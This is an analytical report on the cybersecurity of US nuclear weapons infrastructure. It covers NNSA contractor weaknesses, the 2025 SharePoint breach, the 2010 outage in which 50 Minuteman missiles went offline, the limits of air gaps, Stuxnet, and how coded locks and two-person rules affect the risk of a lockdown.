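Suppliers are another weakness. In 2022, contractors at three sites said they didn't have to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA's rules required it. In 2021, criminals had attacked Sol Oriens, a research subcontractor, with ransomware, software that blocks access to files until the victim pays. Invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects appeared online. The company said it had no sign that the attack involved classified or critical security information. NNSA has since explicitly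 required contractors to monitor their subcontractors and made this part of their yearly evaluations.

More recent audits show that ordinary computers still have security weaknesses. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), by the DOE Office of Inspector General, found that the department and NNSA had fixed some earlier weaknesses. Of 63 recommendations from 2024, 44 were still open, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. The Inspector General issued 33 findings for the 2025 financial year, 13 of which repeated findings from the year before. These numbers cover the whole Energy Department, so some of the problems may be at laboratories that do no weapons work.

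NNSA also has fewer people to check on its contractors, which employ about 70,000 people. Its federal staff fell by 236, or 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 in early financial year 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). The losses have already reduced oversight of nuclear material security, according to Newhouse's *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (2026), which draws on GAO's work. Neither finding is specifically about computers, but rules for contractors are less effective if nobody has time to check compliance.

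### The SharePoint breach of July 2025

In July 2025 hackers broke into NNSA through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups and traced their activity back to 7 July. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations, so the hackers may not have been looking for nuclear secrets in particular.

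The Energy Department's press secretary said that the attack began to affect the department, including NNSA, on 18 July. In a statement that Cyber Daily reprinted, he said the department was "minimally impacted" and credited its security systems and its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service. He said that the attack had affected only a small number of systems and that staff were restoring all of them. It is plausible that using the cloud helped, because the flaws affected servers that organisations ran on their own premises.

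Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said that the attack was not known to have compromised any sensitive or classified information. The anonymous source said this only five days after the attack reached the department, and the statement does not establish that the hackers took nothing.

Later reporting connected the same flaws to the Kansas City plant, which makes more than 80% of the non-nuclear components for US nuclear weapons. An unnamed source told CSO Online, a security publication quoted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, that federal responders were at the plant by early August. That account dates the break-in to August and does not establish whether Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear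 Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, dates it to July, which fits better with the responders' arrival. He writes that the attackers reportedly reached only IT systems.

If so, the breach stayed within office IT. It shows that outsiders could enter the weapons complex's office networks through a flaw in widely used software, but not that they could control machine tools, let alone disable a warhead. However, there is little public evidence about how far they got, and outside observers cannot check how well the plant separates its offices from its production lines.

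The official assurances were also mostly about stolen information, whereas a lockdown depends on whether people can keep working. An attack on office computers can stop physical work without reaching any machinery. According to GAO, criminals hit the Colonial Pipeline company's business systems with ransomware in May 2021. The company disconnected some of its industrial controls to keep the damage from spreading, and much of the southeastern United States temporarily ran short of petrol. Managers at a weapons plant might also have to disconnect equipment to contain an attack.

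### How long work could stop

Public sources give no recovery times for any of these systems, so the periods here are rough judgements. A tracking failure might hold up convoys for hours or days. An attack on office computers could interrupt design work, orders and schedules for days or weeks, depending on how good the backups were and how long investigators took to trust the network again.

Damage to production or test equipment could last for months. Many machines that test weapon parts are one of a kind, so NNSA could not buy replacements off the shelf. Some sites also have no obvious substitute. The Pantex plant in Texas assembles, takes apart and repairs nuclear weapons, and a long stoppage there would delay every type of weapon that needed this work.

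None of this would disable the warheads already on missiles and submarines. They don't need a connection to a factory, and missile and submarine crews could still receive and carry out an order. Technicians do have to replenish the warheads' tritium every few years, because this radioactive gas, which makes the explosion more powerful, decays by about 5% a year. A stoppage of several weeks would disrupt that schedule, but only a much longer one would weaken the force.

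An attacker could do more harm to deployed weapons by letting a plant keep running with faulty equipment than by shutting it down. NNSA uses data from its test machines to certify weapons and judge their reliability. If those data were wrong, defective parts could pass inspection and go into many weapons of the same type before anyone noticed. Engineers would then have to work out which weapons were affected, bring them back by road and repair them one at a time. This method could affect weapons that have no network connection, but the damage would take years to build up and would depend on the fault escaping other checks, so it would be a poor way to disarm a country in a crisis.

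## What happened when 50 missiles dropped off their network in 2010?

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles. For about 45 minutes, they could neither check on the missiles nor send them commands. This is the closest case to a lockdown in the public record, though nobody seems to have caused it on purpose.

The missiles were Minuteman IIIs of the 319th Missile Squadron, whose five launch control centres normally control ten missiles each. According to Borja's *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (2020), each centre can also communicate with all 50, so if one fails, another can take over its missiles.

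VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* reconstructs the night from Air Force emails, internal reports and transcripts of phone calls. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant called a support centre, said "we… have no idea what's happening right now" and hung up to deal with the problem. At 3:17 a.m., officers woke a colonel and first assured him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. If the 45-minute loss of contact was continuous, it had ended by then.

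The crews received "LF Down" warnings, short for "launch facility down". Scully reports in *Probe Into ICBM Glitch To Take Months* that the alarms for intruders and for a warhead separating from its missile also went offline. Commanders warned the country's two other missile bases and the Pentagon's command centre, according to Ploughshares' *50 U.S. Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles Go Offline Due to Engineering Failure* (2010), a digest of news reports. The commanders did not yet know the cause, or whether other missiles had the same problem.

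The Air Force nevertheless told the Associated Press (2010) that it could still monitor the missiles' security. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an article from the military's own press service, reports that guards surveyed all 50 sites with television cameras and inspected them in person, which took several hours. A camera could show that a silo was closed, but not what commands the missile inside might have received, so the Air Force could no longer monitor the missiles' condition.

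### How one centre silenced the other four

The launch control centres had to take turns using the communication channel they shared with the missiles. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, a spokesman for the command that runs the missile force, told Cronk that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the centres' status queries had fallen out of step. The magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

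As a simple model of how this could happen, suppose five centres, A to E, share one line, and each may use it for one second in every five. During its second, a centre requests status reports from its missiles while the other centres don't transmit. No messages overlap, so all of them are readable.

If C's clock ran half a second early, C would start transmitting during B's turn. Their messages would overlap and become unreadable, but A, D and E could still use the line. A small, steady timing error would therefore block messages from two of the squadron's five centres.

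Only a worse fault would cut off communication with all the missiles. If C stopped keeping time altogether and transmitted continuously, its signal would overlap with every other message, and no centre could receive a report from any missile. Transmitting only some of the time could be nearly as disruptive. Suppose C interrupts half of all turns at random, and each status check needs two clear turns, one for the question and one for the answer. Only a quarter of the checks would then succeed, and centres that repeated the failed ones would add more traffic to the line.

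These numbers are invented, and the published accounts don't include how often the faulty centre transmitted. But the model shows why a backup arrangement that works well when a centre goes dead made this other kind of failure worse. A dead centre leaves its turn empty, and another centre can take over its ten missiles, whereas a centre that transmits out of turn can cut off all 50. If each centre had had its own line, the same fault would probably have affected only ten missiles, but no other centre could have taken them over.

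The model may also explain why the crews needed 45 minutes. All five centres would have seen much the same failure, so their displays may not have shown which centre was causing it. General Carrol Chandler, then the Air Force's second most senior officer, called it "a fairly difficult problem to troubleshoot and solve", according to Scully. Once the crews had isolated the fault, they moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre. With only that centre sending queries, no other centre could interfere. Three more centres soon rejoined the network, while the last stayed offline so that engineers could study it.

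The recovery depended on people who understood the equipment. Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, told VICE News that such a recovery might become harder as the military replaces its old machines, because staff may no longer know how the systems work.

### Power cut, broken cable or loose card?

The Atlantic's *Power Failure Shuts Down Squadron of Nuclear Missiles* (2010) broke the story on Tuesday 26 October and quoted a senior military official who suspected a breach in the underground cables. The article first described the incident as a "power failure", which The Atlantic later changed to "engineering failure". It also said that the failure had affected "a half dozen individual silos", which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 50 missiles. The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*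 attributed the problem to the cable system but also quoted Thomas, who blamed a particular piece of communications hardware.

The Air Force said there had been no power cut. By Wednesday, engineers from Warren and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah thought they had found the faulty part and were trying to reproduce the failure. Thomas still could not tell the Taipei Times (2010) whether the fault lay in the part itself, in its installation or in the way it was "queried".

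In a report dated 15 November, investigators traced the outage to a launch control computer where a replacement circuit card was not fully in its slot. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) quotes the report and puts the gap at an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimetres). VICE News gives a sixteenth of an inch and says a maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours before the outage. The card may have been loose from the start, or small vibrations may have shifted it.

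The investigators' explanation deserves much more weight than the early reports, because it is based on an examination of the equipment and fits the Air Force's description of a centre transmitting at the wrong time. The cable theory was still a reasonable first guess, since buried cables connect the centres to the missiles and a jammed cable can look much like a broken one to a crew that has stopped receiving messages.

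Cronk's article also wrongly gives Warren 450 Minuteman missiles, which was the size of the whole national force. Warren had 150, in three squadrons. Its other two squadrons kept working, as did the 300 missiles in Montana and North Dakota, so the outage affected a third of the base's missiles and a ninth of the country's.

No account reports any loss of submarines or bombers either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argues that such a brief outage could hardly have tempted Russia to attack. Russian leaders would have had to be considering an attack at that moment, know about the failure, and fear 1,550 American warheads but not 1,500. The argument is convincing for a short failure in one squadron, but it would not apply to a fault that spread through the force.

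### Could the missiles still have been launched?

The Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, and Thomas repeated this in AFP's *US nuclear missiles go offline after computer glitch* (2010). Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, disagreed. He wrote in his New York Times essay *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017) that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders.

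Both statements can be partly true, because Blair was writing about the underground crews and the Air Force was including its airborne launch aircraft. Scully reports that during the outage the 50 missiles could be launched only from such an aircraft. The president had therefore lost his usual way of launching them but still had a backup.

That backup would have helped only if it was ready in time. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody activated it, because the country was not on high alert. The published accounts do not say how long activation would have taken. An aircraft might already have been in position if a crisis had been building for days, but it might have been too late in a surprise attack. Thomas told the newspaper that the squadron's wartime capability was never "significantly" affected, which is easier to defend than the "never affected" that Air & Space Forces Magazine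 attributes to him.

Soon after the outage, Blair also argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch. The Air Force responded to such fears by saying there was never any danger of such a launch.

Borja's study supports Blair on how the safeguard works. The ground centres normally block launch commands from the air, but they could not during the outage. The airborne backup protected the "always" requirement, but the loss of the ground crews' block weakened the "never" requirement.

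Blair called an unauthorised launch a "remote, worst-case scenario", and he acknowledged that the missiles would reject an order without the proper unlock codes, which few people can normally obtain. In his 2010 article he wrote that the missiles would wait about half an hour before carrying out an illicit command, so that crews could cancel it, but in his 2017 article he wrote that they would fire instantly. He may have had different situations in mind, but he did not explain the difference.

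Both sides also had reasons to present the outage as they did. Blair had long campaigned to take missiles off high alert. The administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve the New START treaty, and a story about unreliable missiles gave its opponents an argument. The outage weakened one safeguard, but others, such as the codes, were still in place. The Air Force's claim that there was "never any danger" was too confident, because its officers didn't know what was wrong for much of the outage.

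### The warnings of 1998

An anonymous officer told The Atlantic, "We've never had something as big as this happen." He said the military could cope with five, six or seven missiles out of contact at a time but had never lost "complete command and control and functionality" of 50. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quoted only the end of his statement, which makes his alarm sound like a denial that the Air Force had lost control on this occasion.

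Such failures were rare. A former launch officer who had served in the affected squadron wrote in the Washington Examiner's *50 Nuclear Missiles Drop Offline* that he saw only three or four cases of a single missile dropping out in four years. But whole squadrons had dropped out before. On 5 June 1998, the Air Force briefly lost the ability to monitor an entire squadron while workers were installing circuit cards in a launch control computer. It happened again on 28 August, according to VICE News. Thomas said the earlier failures occurred at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, though the accounts do not match each date to a base.

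Engineers investigating in 1998 found another loose card in the same type of computer. They recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards, including laying a straightedge across the tops after replacing one to check that none stuck out. The Air Force never carried out some of the recommendations. The 2010 investigators wrote that the straightedge "may have prevented the situation completely".

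By 2010, the Air Force seems to have partly forgotten the earlier failures. Its experts found them in maintenance records on the Tuesday after the outage, three days too late to help the crews. In 2011, the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect jamming, updated software, and hardware to check the cards and hold them in place, according to Borja. These changes should make the same accident less likely and easier to diagnose, but they do not show that the shared channel would survive a different fault.

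Loose cards had twice caused the same symptoms without any attacker, which makes a malicious cause for the 2010 outage much less likely. But the precedents also show a weakness in the design, because one technician's mistake could cut off communication with a squadron's missiles. The Air Force paid for a permanent repair only after at least three such failures.

### What a later review may have found

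According to Blair, President Obama was not satisfied with the explanation that a loose card was to blame, and ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. VICE News says the investigation produced an 88-page report called "Red Domino", completed in December 2011 and still classified. In a 2017 essay, reproduced in full in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair wrote that officials involved in the investigation had told him of several deficiencies. One could have allowed hackers to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. He implied that the government had since fixed this deficiency.

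A failure of the missiles' guidance systems would have been far more serious than the 2010 outage. The crews restored contact with all 50 missiles in less than an hour because the missiles themselves were undamaged. Without working guidance, the missiles would have been useless even if every message had arrived, and the airborne backup could not have solved the problem.

Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel and a co-author of Red Domino, disputes Blair's account. He told VICE News that the investigators "really didn't find anything". Morris had direct knowledge of the report, while Blair was relaying what unnamed officials had told him. Morris might have had a different idea of what counted as a major weakness. Blair's essay does not mention Red Domino by name, so his officials might also have been describing other work.

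Nobody else has publicly confirmed the guidance weakness with independent evidence. Borja cites Blair's essay but notes that the review's conclusions remain classified. The claim is plausible because Blair knew the missile force well and had good contacts. But one report based on anonymous officials is not enough to establish it, especially when someone who helped write the review has denied it on the record.

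More of the record may come out through the courts. Courthouse News reported that Speaking Truth to Power, a group that campaigns for openness about nuclear weapons, sued the military for records of the outage after its requests went unanswered. Its founder, the lawyer Jules Zacher, later published many of the documents that VICE News based its account on. The group also sued for the release of Red Domino, but the report was still secret when Borja published her study in 2020.

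## How far do air gaps protect nuclear systems?

An air gap keeps out an attacker who needs a live connection, but it does much less against a program or part that somebody carries in. Every isolated computer needs repairs and new software at some point, which gives attackers recurring opportunities to get such a program or part inside. In a nuclear force, these opportunities make sabotage possible, but they do not make it easy for an outsider to take and keep control, which a lasting lockdown would probably require.

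### What still gets across

An air-gapped control computer has no cable or radio link to the outside, so someone searching the internet for badly protected machines cannot find it, and a program that spreads over networks cannot reach it. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down its safety displays for five hours. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a report for a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, uses the case to show how operators could lose the ability to monitor vital equipment. Slammer spread only over network connections, so a complete air gap would have stopped it.

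An air gap also limits what an intruder can do after getting a program inside. The intruder cannot see whether the program works, send it new instructions or correct it when an engineer changes the equipment, so the program has to contain all its instructions from the start.

An air-gapped computer still exchanges data with the outside world. A technician brings updates on a disk or laptop, usually with a second authorised person present. Someone may also plug in test equipment, copy out the error log, or replace a worn circuit board with one from a supplier. A warhead with no network connection may likewise be connected to other computers throughout its life. According to GAO, NNSA's working definition of weapons IT includes the equipment that connects to a weapon for testing, configuration and safety.

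British submarines are more isolated on patrol than in port. Michael Fallon, a former defence secretary, said that they "operate in isolation when they are out on patrol". Chatham House, a research institute in London, accepts that this leaves an attacker fewer opportunities, but notes that workers install new software and hardware ashore during construction and maintenance. If a contractor installed a corrupted component before departure, the submarine would take it to sea, where the crew would have few spare parts and no outside engineers.

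### One-way links

Complete isolation is inconvenient because someone has to visit a machine to check its status. Engineers can avoid this with a one-way link, also called a data diode. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. Nothing in it can send light back, so no change of settings can reverse the link. An ordinary firewall is software that decides which traffic may pass, so a mistake in its settings can let traffic through in both directions.

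The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. If an alarm at a storage site sends its signal out through a one-way link, guards can read the alarm from a distance, but nobody can use the link to switch it off. An inward link protects well against spying because secrets cannot leak out through it, but it protects poorly against a lockdown because a harmful file can still arrive with the useful data.

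One-way links also have practical drawbacks. The sender never gets confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat anything important. Staff still need another way to install updates, which may become the weak point.

Launch equipment cannot rely on an outward link alone because it has to accept orders. The radio broadcast to a submerged submarine is an inward link, since the crew listens without replying. Nobody can use the broadcast to exchange messages with the submarine's computers or to find its position from a reply. However, the receiver picks up whatever the transmitter sends, so the crew needs codes and procedures to recognise a genuine order.

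### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-documented case of software damaging isolated nuclear equipment. It targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The computers controlling the centrifuges had no internet connection, and investigators think the program arrived on portable drives or engineers' laptops. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

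The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months, and the plant continued to produce enriched uranium. The damage was expensive and confusing for the operators, but Stuxnet did not lock them out of the plant.

The attack also took years to prepare. Analysts at Symantec, a security company, traced work on an early version back to 2005, about four years before the main damage. The programmers needed to know which controllers the plant used, how its engineers had grouped the centrifuges and which speeds would harm them. According to press reports, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet and tested it on similar centrifuges, but neither government has acknowledged this.

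Stuxnet's makers had limited control over it once they had released it. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz, and this spread helped researchers find it. An attacker who wanted to disable missiles at a chosen hour could not accept that much uncertainty.

Natanz was also an easier target than a deployed weapon. It was a civilian-run plant with commercial industrial controllers, which an attacker could buy and practise on. International inspectors visited regularly and published the number of centrifuges. The centrifuges ran continuously at speeds close to what their materials could bear, so a wrong command could break them. A missile in a silo contains specialised military electronics that outsiders cannot buy, and it sits idle nearly all the time. An attacker might stop it from responding, but could hardly test the method first or confirm afterwards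 that it had worked.

In a separate chapter on command systems, Chatham House says that attackers targeting NC3 would have to map the system, understand how its parts depend on each other, deal with the backups, and write and test a program that fits. They might have to revise their work if the owner changed the configuration. Only a few states could attempt this, and they would need good sources inside the system.

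Stuxnet is better evidence about weapons plants than about missile silos, because weapons plants, like the enrichment plant it attacked at Natanz, have large numbers of industrial controllers. A patient attacker might ruin parts or slow production at a weapons plant, as happened at Natanz, long before finding a way to stop a missile from launching.

### Networks that were less isolated than people thought

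In *Project on Nuclear Issues*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues (2017) say it is "not always the case" that air gaps protect nuclear command systems, though people often assume they do. Their evidence about the land-based missiles comes from an article by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, so it does not independently support what Blair wrote elsewhere.

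Blair described one such case in the essay that Gulf News reprinted. In the mid-1990s, he wrote, the Pentagon discovered a weakness that could have let outside hackers take control of a radio transmitter in Maine. The Navy used this transmitter to send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Blair called the weakness a "firewall breach", which suggests that the station already had an outside connection and relied on software to filter it.

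Blair had learned of this from interviews with military officials, and his essay cites no document or named witness. The story is plausible because he knew the subject well and described a specific change that followed. But it is a single secondhand account, and it describes a possible attack rather than an actual one.

Blair wrote that the Navy changed its procedures after the discovery, requiring crews to verify any unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it. This protects well against a forged order, because an intruder who controlled the transmitter would also need to deceive the second source.

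The same rule makes a lockdown slightly easier, because an attacker who wanted to prevent a surprise order from being obeyed would have to silence only one of the two sources. Suppose, as an invented example, that each source has a 95% chance of getting through. A crew that may act on either one will hear from at least one more than 99% of the time, while a crew that needs both will hear from both only about 90% of the time. The rule covers only orders that arrive "out of the blue", so it might matter less in a crisis that crews had followed for days.

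The 2008 infection of American military networks is much better documented. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, revealed it in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that somebody had inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on the drive copied itself onto a network of US Central Command, which runs operations in that region, and spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems.

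According to CHDS, a homeland security centre, Lynn later explained that it had crossed when someone used a portable drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," he said. The separation between the networks had failed because of an everyday task, and nobody had needed to break any encryption.

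Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that removing the program took nearly 14 months. It also reports that some insiders questioned Lynn's claim that a foreign intelligence agency was responsible. The evidence about the air gap is the same whoever was responsible, and it would be more worrying if an ordinary worm had got that far without anyone directing it there.

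Lynn was worried about spying, and wrote that the program was in a position to send data to foreign servers. Sending data out of a classified network would also have required some route back across the gap. He did not say that the infection had reached nuclear command systems or stopped anyone from working. The incident shows that software can enter a classified network and stay there for a long time, but not that an outsider could direct the network's equipment.

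The Pentagon's press service did not publish its account of the breach, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), until August 2010. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer correctly wrote in 2018 that no one had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. But if the military kept its worst network breach secret for two years, the lack of disclosures is only weak evidence that no such attack has occurred.

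In January 2009, the Conficker worm infected the French navy's internal network. Chatham House attributes the infection to a failure to install Microsoft's updates and says the worm disrupted logistics and communications. The defence ministry denied reports that aircraft had been unable to download flight plans. People who think a network is closed may be slower to update it, and one infected device can then do more harm.

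### Was the floppy-disk system safer?

Age seems to have protected some of the American command network. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends emergency action messages to the nuclear forces, dates from 1963. When GAO reviewed it in 2016, it still ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. According to the public radio station WRVO (2016), a Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use "because, in short, it still works". It had only 175 users, at missile, bomber, tanker, munitions and intelligence posts.

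The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in June 2019. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, the system's commander, argued that its age made it secure. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said, according to Insinna's *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. An IP address identifies a machine on the internet or on a private network that works the same way.

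Rossi was right that most attackers would not know where to begin with such an old system. Their usual tools work on modern networks, and few of them could get access to a similar machine to practice on. Old programs also tend to be much shorter, so they are likely to contain fewer errors. Conant and colleagues give a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code. By that rule, a modern operating system with 15 million lines would contain about 15,000 errors, some of which an attacker could use.

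Rossi's claim is still too strong, because software can enter a computer from a disk as well as through a network address. Floppy disks are portable storage, like the flash drive of 2008. Air Force programmers were also constantly rewriting the system's software, especially the parts that missile crews see on their screens. Each new version had to come from other computers, and the security of those computers matters as much as the age of the machine that receives it. Rossi also acknowledged recent improvements to the system's speed or connectivity, and more connectivity would weaken his argument.

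Keeping a system's software secret offers little protection once the details are public. Conant and colleagues note that the types of operating system aboard American and British missile submarines had become public knowledge, so attackers could concentrate on flaws in those systems. A navy cannot easily replace an operating system after such a disclosure.

The equipment's age also creates a risk, even without an attacker. GAO found that spare parts for the messaging system were hard to obtain because manufacturers no longer made them. Technicians repaired broken parts by hand, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a single copper wire. The Air Force used civilian specialists because airmen would have needed years of training. If several of those specialists left, or a rare component ran out, the military could lose the system.

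Other old equipment has no programmers to maintain it. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped issuing updates, so the owner can find a flaw but not fix it. Sometimes spare parts are available only second-hand, which makes their origin harder to check. Age therefore protects a system best when it has few connections, few users and a staff that can still repair and change it. The messaging system barely met those conditions in 2019.

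Such a situation can last for years, even when a replacement is planned. In 2016, officials expected to remove the floppy disks by September 2017 and replace the whole system by 2020. The disks stayed almost two years longer than planned, and in October 2019 officers said only that the Air Force was looking for a replacement.

### Parts and people inside the gap

An air gap cannot help if the equipment was compromised when it arrived. Lynn warned that someone could insert harmful code into software during development, or hide a "kill switch" in a computer chip during manufacture. He wrote that such tampering was "almost impossible to detect", and that the Pentagon had already found counterfeit hardware in systems it had bought. He considered a programme to certify trustworthy chip makers a good start, but not a complete solution.

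How well an air gap protects against a hidden fault depends on what triggers the fault. An air gap helps against a kill switch that needs an outside signal, because it can keep the signal from arriving. A "logic bomb", which is code that causes a malfunction when a chosen condition occurs, such as a date or a particular command, needs no connection. This would be sabotage rather than a lockdown through a network, but the effect on a launch crew would be the same. The attacker would have to choose the condition years in advance without knowing when a crisis would come. If the condition occurred too early, it would reveal the fault and give engineers time to repair it.

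NNSA depends on contractors for thousands of weapon parts, according to GAO. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote NNSA's warning that the trend towards foreign suppliers "may pose risks to these weapons and systems". They add that secure American factories make many of the key weapon components, but that we cannot assume the same of NC3 parts. Supply-chain tampering may therefore threaten the command network more than the warheads.

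Responsibility for checking the parts has not always been clear. In November 2021, NNSA found significant ambiguity about who should manage cyber risks in its new weapons. It then held four exercises in which experts took a fictional weapon through its whole life to work out who should do what. The B61-12 bomb already had a digital control unit by then, so the agency was settling some of these duties rather late.

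Insiders are the other problem, because a technician with permission to enter the room has already crossed the air gap and may do harm deliberately or by using the wrong drive. Isolation can increase an attacker's interest in insiders, since they may offer the only way in. However, an insider can usually reach only some of the equipment. One person at one site might disable a computer, but stopping missiles at several bases would require many insiders or a corrupted part that went to all those bases.

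### How far officials trust isolation

The Department of Defense says isolation keeps the older systems' cyber vulnerability low, and NNSA found little computing to attack in its reviews of older warheads. Both findings support air gaps, but they come from the organisations responsible for the equipment. They also apply mainly to designs that the United States is replacing with more digital ones.

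The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was much less confident in 2013. It concluded that the country could not be sure its critical computer systems would work under attack from a capable and well-funded opponent, and that no technical measure could protect the Pentagon completely. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider this assessment more realistic than the government's 2018 statement that NC3 "remains assured and effective". They say that statement could be true only when it was made.

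The board's warning covered military systems in general. It asked the Pentagon to assess at once whether nuclear forces in particular would survive the most serious cyber threats, but it did not find that they would fail. Its conclusion is a good reason to test the equipment behind an air gap before accepting isolation as proof of safety, though it gives no reason to think that someone has already crossed the air gaps around American missiles.

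Blair challenged the official account more directly, attributing the disputed weakness in the Minuteman guidance systems to internet connections at the silos. That would mean some of the older equipment was never fully isolated. If he was right, the Pentagon was mistaken about its own connections, and the air gap it assumed gave that equipment no protection.

In 2017 the Defense Science Board recommended building a "thin line" of especially well-protected nuclear and conventional strike systems. A small group of systems is easier to isolate and inspect than the Pentagon's whole network, which had 15,000 separate networks and seven million devices when Lynn described it. The military would still have to bring in updates and spare parts, but it could examine each one more carefully. It would also need to check that the systems did not all depend on the same part.

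## Do launch codes, two-person rules and guards prevent a lockdown?

Launch codes, two-person rules and guards do little to prevent a lockdown, because their main purpose is to stop people from firing or stealing weapons without permission. Several of them keep a weapon unusable until a code arrives or two people agree, so an attacker can keep the weapon unusable by stopping the code from arriving.

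Requiring two locks to open instead of one makes unauthorised use of a weapon less likely, but makes proper orders more likely to fail. For example, using invented figures, if a single lock wrongly opens for one in 1,000 unauthorised attempts and wrongly stays shut for one in 1,000 proper orders, adding a second, independent lock of the same quality means that an intruder gets through only once in a million attempts, but nearly two in 1,000 proper orders fail. Designers usually accept this trade-off because an unwanted nuclear explosion is worse than a weapon that fails to work.

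Official standards also lean towards "never". The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) contains four standards. Three aim to prevent an explosion or launch through accident, error or deliberate misuse, and the fourth covers security. None requires a weapon to work when the president orders its use, though one wouldn't expect a safety manual to include that requirement. The Pentagon's public handbook limits the chance of a premature detonation under normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. It sets no similar limit on the chance that a safeguard blocks a proper order.

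NNSA's sabotage rules cover the opposite danger, "denial of authorized use". The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) defines this as any unauthorised act that would prevent a weapon's authorised use or intended functioning. Unlike a lockdown, the term includes sabotage by hand, but it applies to the weapon and not to the base or the radio link, which a lockdown could also affect.

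The stated purpose of the Department of Energy's *Security and Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2001) was only to prevent deliberate unauthorised use. By the time of the department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015), officials had added preventing denial to that purpose. The 2026 order requires NNSA and its contractors to look for tampered parts, check that nobody has altered the control devices, and assess whether each protection weakens another. They must also document the trade-offs, so someone should now be asking whether stronger protection against unauthorised use makes a lockout more likely.

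### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Some of its equipment and cabling may be outside the weapon. The Pentagon distinguishes PALs from the coded controls built into missiles and bombers. On a bomber, for example, the code completes a circuit that the crew needs to arm its bombs or cruise missiles. A crew without the code cannot use the weapon with either type of control.

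According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside, which they receive with the launch order once the president has authorised it. If that message were blocked, a loyal crew in any of the three forces could not fire.

*The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from an Air Force public affairs office, says that Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, which is responsible for the government's encryption, supply the Minuteman codes to the president and the launch crews. If those codes did not match the ones in the missiles, the crews would be locked out even without enemy involvement. The agencies surely check for this, but the published accounts do not describe how, or how quickly they could issue replacements.

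Changing the codes in the missiles is slow. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota do it every year and have to go to the silos, which can take up to 20 hours, according to a base release reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Extra guards go with them, and the launch crews stay on alert.

Crews have to visit each silo to change its missile's codes, so an intruder on a network probably could not change them remotely. That is good protection against a lockdown, but it would also make a mistake slow to correct. If a base had to recode 150 missiles at 20 hours each, ten teams working without a break would need more than 12 days. The number of teams is a guess, and the Air Force might work faster in an emergency, but it could hardly finish within the half-hour flight of a Russian missile.

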